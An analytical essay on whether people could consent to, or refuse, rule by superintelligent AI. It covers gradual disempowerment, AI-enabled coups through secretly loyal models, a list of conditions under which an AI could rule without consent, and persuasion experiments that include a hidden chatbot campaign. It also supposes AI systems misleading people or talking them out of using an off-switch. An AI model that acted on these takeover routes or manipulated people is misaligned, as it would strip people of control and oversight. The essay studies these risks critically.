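Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that only consent could have first brought people under authority, because people are "nearly equal" in physical strength and even in mental powers. Nobody could rule a village alone, since a few neighbours could overpower him in his sleep. But a superintelligence that controlled thousands of armed robots would be far more powerful than anyone, so his argument would not apply to it.

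### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their power without any AI trying to take it. They think states and markets serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy. States and markets also can't function without people, who supply most of the labour, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may be more important than it looks, because nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

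In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, a share that has stayed fairly stable for more than a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and, without another source of income, much of their influence over what companies produce. Governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would have less reason to pay for schools or to worry about displeasing citizens.

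No one would have to plan this. A company that kept people in charge of decisions could lose business to a faster competitor that didn't, and a country that relied on human soldiers might fear one with autonomous weapons. Companies that gained from automation could also spend some of their profits lobbying against rules that would slow it down. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to depend on AI to draft laws and explain them.

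In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in how the world develops. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either outcome could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Drago and Laine call a related danger the "intelligence curse". Governments and companies that get their income from AI would lose their reason to invest in people, much as some oil states have. They expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to drive its lorries and guard its palaces. AI and robots could eventually do those jobs too.

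Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies grew to a share as large as oil's in those countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse was setting in. But Norway is one of the world's best-governed countries, so a government's source of income doesn't by itself determine how it treats people.

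### Coups with fewer people

A small group could also use AI to seize power quickly. Coup plotters normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, then wait for the army and the civil service to start using it. A few people with sole access to the most capable models could use them to plan a takeover and develop weapons that nobody else had.

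Such a ruler would still depend on the obedience of the AI systems that had replaced the guards. If those systems refused illegal orders, they could stop a coup as the Soviet troops did. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models to refuse to assist coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. But if the systems had aims of their own, the ruler might have given them the kind of power held by the Roman guards who murdered several emperors and chose their successors.

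### Could ownership, law and votes protect people?

People who no longer worked could still own shares in AI companies, vote for governments that taxed those companies and go to court if someone took their property. Pensioners already live somewhat like this. They do little paid work, but governments in many democracies treat them generously, partly because so many of them vote.

Norway also shows that a country can share wealth that few of its people helped to produce. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that countries that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it discovered oil. That is a good reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI does most of the work.

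Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem elsewhere, because people living on state payments would depend more on the state while it depended less on them. A government could threaten to cut off its critics' income, and they could no longer threaten to withhold taxes. Pensioners live on state payments too, but they are safer than people in an automated economy would be, because their children work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Younger people also have a reason to defend pensions, since they expect to grow old.

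This doesn't show that law and votes would fail. Many governments obey courts that have no soldiers. But someone has to enforce a ruling against a powerful person who ignores it. If machines did the enforcing, people's rights would depend on who controlled the machines. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very serious one.

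### Could people cut off the machines' supplies?

An AI runs on chips, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Those factories need electricity, pure chemicals and spare parts from many countries. Truck drivers, miners and technicians could therefore stop an AI economy even after AI had replaced most office workers. An AI that got rid of the people who maintained its power supply would soon lose power.

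Drago and Laine accept that people might keep physical jobs for a while, but expect robots to take over more of this work as the technology improves. Until then, a patient AI could cooperate with people and pay them well. Most workers might never learn what their work was for. Their jobs would seem normal, so they would have no reason to strike.

An AI's dependence on people gives them power only if enough of them recognise the danger while they are still hard to replace. An AI with stockpiles of spare parts might need to manage without human workers for just a few months. Nobody knows how long it will take before machines can build and repair everything they need.

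### Would people resist?

The newest criticism of these forecasts is that they portray people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail how the loss of influence would reinforce itself, but leave out the resistance that would slow it. People form opinions about a new technology, organise, and fight over it. He thinks even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the AI arrives.

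Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Highly skilled professionals may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, for example, while the Chinese government could control both AI and public discussion of it more tightly.

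Jedlička is right that history makes it unlikely people would lose power without resisting, but resistance can fail. The Luddites' impact was short-lived, as he acknowledges, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood's writers won because studios still needed scripts from them. Jedlička also expects some people to side with AI because their jobs or incomes depend on it, so the resistance might have to fight those people before it could confront any machine.

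His point about differences between countries could count against his optimism too. If one country limited automation to protect its workers and another didn't, the second might become richer and better armed. The first country's citizens could then remain powerful at home but still have to accept the second country's terms.

### When refusal stops working

An AI, or a group of people using one, could rule without consent if refusing to obey had too little effect. That would require most of the following:

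- It can do without people's work, or replace those who stop before it runs short of anything essential.
- Its police and soldiers are machines that will not change sides, or people too few and well rewarded to do so.
- It can find and divide opponents before they become numerous enough to protect one another.
- People cannot cut off its electricity, destroy its computers or get help from a rival power strong enough to do so.

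An AI that met only the first condition would be like an oil-rich ruler who still fears revolt. One that met only the second could put down protests, but would run short of power and parts if technicians stayed at home. It might avoid confrontation by keeping people content or misleading them, so that few wanted to refuse.

Existing AI systems don't meet these conditions, since people still run the mines, power stations and armies that the systems would need. If automation continues, some people will probably lose their power to refuse sooner than others. Office workers may become easy to replace well before electricians do, and a government could automate its surveillance before its army. People will therefore have the most power to set limits on AI while it still depends on them, but the danger will also be easiest to dismiss then.

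## If people agreed to be ruled by an AI, would that be consent?

An AI that could not rule people against their will might still win their agreement. Suppose a country holds a referendum on letting a superintelligence govern it. Nobody threatens the voters or tampers with the count, and 70% vote yes. Their votes would amount to consent only if they made up their own minds, knew the main risks, could have voted no, and could still withdraw their agreement later.

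### How persuasive AI already is

An AI campaigning for a yes vote could hold a private conversation with every voter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on such conversations. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

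Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

The more claims a model made, the more it persuaded people, but the less accurate it tended to be. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a side effect of making as many claims as possible rather than what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

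AI is also more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited members of the public, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The table shows how far each group shifted people's agreement, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
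|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The people reading the replies could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

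Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. But this fading matters little if nobody can undo the vote, because the effect only has to last until polling day.

Voting is also an action, and what gets people to act may differ from what changes their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight methods at getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got them to act on views they held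 anyway.

The researchers paid all these people to sit through a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots looked for chances to slip in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

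The hidden campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary). A single, openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the payment, the open conversation would have gained the chatbot's side 21 percentage points, and the hidden campaign about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

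The chatbot running the hidden campaign had few chances to make its arguments. Four in ten participants never saw them, and the rest usually saw only a passing mention. Participants still rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The result is reassuring about companies that might secretly adjust a chatbot's instructions, but less so about a referendum, when people would be asking their chatbots about the subject anyway.

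### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Many medical ethicists think that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons and lets her weigh them. Manipulation bypasses her ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

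The line between manipulation and other kinds of influence is hard to draw in practice. People believe much of what others tell them without thinking it through, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, and this usually isn't manipulation. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden either, since most people notice when someone is nagging them or making them feel guilty. A surgeon who tells patients that 90% survive an operation may get more of them to agree than one who tells them that 10% die. Both are telling the truth, and philosophers disagree about whether choosing the first wording on purpose is manipulative.

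An AI that wins people over with facts seems to be on the right side of this line, but the same AI might produce a yes or a no in a referendum, depending on its instructions. In the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the AI argued against whatever each person already believed. This moved supporters of the basic income 0.42 standard deviations away from it and opponents 0.22 towards it. The two groups can't both have moved closer to the truth unless it lies somewhere between their views. A good barrister can also argue either side, which is why courts hear both, and voters would need an equally capable advocate for a no vote.

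If people agreed to be ruled by an AI, counting the manipulative tactics it used wouldn't settle how much of their agreement came from those tactics. Akbulut and colleagues tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

None of these experiments measures what a superintelligence could do. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points. But the trend comes from models that exchanged text with strangers for a few minutes. A superintelligence might spend years earning someone's trust first, or find methods of manipulation that people have no defences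 against, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests. There may also be a limit to how far people can be persuaded, even by a superintelligence.

### Agreeing to what nobody can explain

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people could never control a superintelligence, thinks they could not give informed consent to one either. People can't consent to what they don't understand, and in his view nobody can explain or predict what a superintelligence would do. He therefore considers building one an unethical experiment on everyone alive.

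His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that some of an AI's decisions would be impossible to explain even in principle. A useful explanation has to be simpler than a complete description of the system, yet keep everything that affected the decision, and some information can't be shortened without losing part of it. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no code can give each of the eight its own shorter string.

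The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to complete explanations. Consent requires only that people know the main risks. The argument would also apply to surgeons, whose brains hold far more information than they could explain to a patient.

Patients often consent to operations they couldn't explain. This is acceptable because they can rely on what other people know. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient how earlier patients fared. If 300 similar operations have been done without a death, the patient can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, because with a 1% risk, 300 operations would pass without a death only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

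The first country to hand its government to a superintelligence would have no earlier cases to go by. It might know of thousands of smaller decisions the AI had made well while people could still overrule it. But an AI with aims of its own would have had good reason to behave well then.

A patient who knows no anatomy still has some reason to trust a surgeon, because a surgeon who lies about the risks can lose her licence. Nobody could punish an AI that ran the courts, so people deciding whether to be ruled by it would not have that reason to trust it.

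Voters could ask another AI for a second opinion, as patients can ask another doctor. How much this helped would depend on how independent the two AIs were. If each misses a serious danger 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 1% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, both may miss it 10% of the time.

Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore holds up better than his argument for it. Voters wouldn't need to understand the first superintelligence themselves, but they would need someone trustworthy who did, and there is currently no such person.

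People can also knowingly accept a risk that nobody can measure. In 1967 Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart failure, agreed to the first human-to-human heart transplant. He lived another 18 days. Washkansky risked only his own life, whereas the 70% who voted yes would also risk the lives of their children and of the 30% who voted no.

### Would a kind ruler still be a master?

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly said that once computers took control, they might keep people as pets if people were lucky. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) objects that nobody should want to depend on that kind of luck, even if the machines turned out to be kind.

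Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. This is true even if it never interferes. A slave with a gentle master might do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him. Sparrow thinks people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position, and would try to please it much as dogs try to please their owners.

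If he is right, people's consent would not last, because even if they genuinely agreed to the AI's rule at first, it would soon make no difference whether they still did. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom once to give up every later use of it.

Sparrow accepts that AI could be useful as what some people imagine, a civil servant that asks people what they want and then does it. But he argues that people are free under a government only if they can stop it when it fails to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. He expects that a superintelligence could prevent that.

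Designers might instead give the AI a constitution, with limits it could never want to break. Sparrow doubts that they could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and warns that locking in its aims would also lock in any mistakes. He adds that people would be unfree even if the AI never wanted to harm them, because it could if it wanted to.

This last point seems too strong. The Danish army could probably overthrow the Danish government, but few people would call Danes the army's slaves. The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a similar objection to Pettit in 2017, arguing that a large enough group of citizens could always dominate the rest if it chose to.

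Pettit's defenders can reply that soldiers would have to agree on a coup, and many would refuse. Human constitutions work similarly, because judges and officials can disobey a president who breaks the rules. But thousands of copies of one AI model might all make the same choice. Limits on an AI ruler would be more effective if people, or AI systems from other developers, had the power to enforce them.

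Another reply is that welfare matters more than independence. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, many from causes that doctors can prevent or treat. If an AI ruler could save them, their parents might care much more about that than about being dominated. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

But even if the exchange were worth making, people would be giving up their freedom, with no remedy if the AI became less kind. They also might not need to make it. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people could get the economic benefits from systems that are superintelligent only in narrow fields. For example, an AI that was brilliant only at medicine could save children's lives without governing anyone.

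### Would an off-switch remove the domination?

A working off-switch would answer much of Sparrow's argument, because people could remove an AI that stopped serving them. Their freedom would then depend partly on how much they would lose by switching it off. Suppose the AI ran the hospitals, banks and power stations, and switching it off would cost the country 20% of its income. The AI could take almost that much for its own purposes before the country would be better off without it.

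It would also matter who held the switch. If only the president could use it, everyone else would depend on the president as well as the AI. If a majority could use it, they might keep an AI that treated them well and a minority badly. And if the AI could talk people out of using the switch every time they considered it, its rule would be just as secure as if there were no switch.

People could reduce these problems by keeping smaller vetoes too. Human judges could overturn individual decisions, so nobody would have to shut down the hospitals to correct one unfair tax bill. The AI's authority could also end every four years unless people voted to renew it, which would protect them even if they hadn't noticed a particular problem. Keeping enough trained staff to run essential services would make it easier to refuse. An AI under all these restrictions would be more like a civil service than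 a master.

### Has the public agreed to superintelligence?

No country has held a referendum on whether companies should build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

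The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety. More than 71,000 people have signed, but that is fewer than one in 100,000 people worldwide, and they chose to take part. The Statement doesn't specify how much public support would be enough, or in which countries. Even overwhelming support wouldn't be consent in the medical sense, since one patient can't consent to another's operation.

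Surveys are better evidence of what the public thinks. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser also cites a separate Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

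People can be concerned about something and still agree to it, as a patient may fear an operation and still want it. Some polls measure more directly what people want to happen. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. These polls suggest that most Americans haven't agreed to the present pace. They don't show what people in other countries think, although a superintelligence would affect them too.

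### Does using AI count as agreeing to it?

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and voters keep electing governments that let companies build more capable ones. Some people might take this as sufficient agreement, whatever those users and voters tell pollsters. The philosopher John Locke similarly argued in 1689 that anyone who owned land in a country, or merely travelled on its roads, had tacitly consented to obey its laws.

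David Hume argued that staying in a country doesn't necessarily show consent to its government. One of his examples is a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can't leave it without drowning. Another is a poor peasant who has no real choice about leaving his country, because he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Someone who objects to superintelligence has even less choice, because moving abroad would not get her away from it.

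People do have more choice about whether to use a chatbot, but using one means agreeing to much less than being ruled by an AI. A customer who pays for help with her letters hasn't agreed to whatever the company builds with the money. She may not even be glad that the product exists. Two translators might both prefer a world without AI, yet each use it for fear of losing work to the other. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

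A stronger argument is that elected governments could consent on their citizens' behalf. They already approve dangerous things, such as nuclear power stations, without asking every citizen, and most people accept their right to do so. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and they can't authorise a risk to everyone else by voting for it. Voters can also replace a government that approves a bad power station, and the next government can close it. If nobody could switch off a superintelligence, though, the government that allowed it would have decided for every later electorate too.
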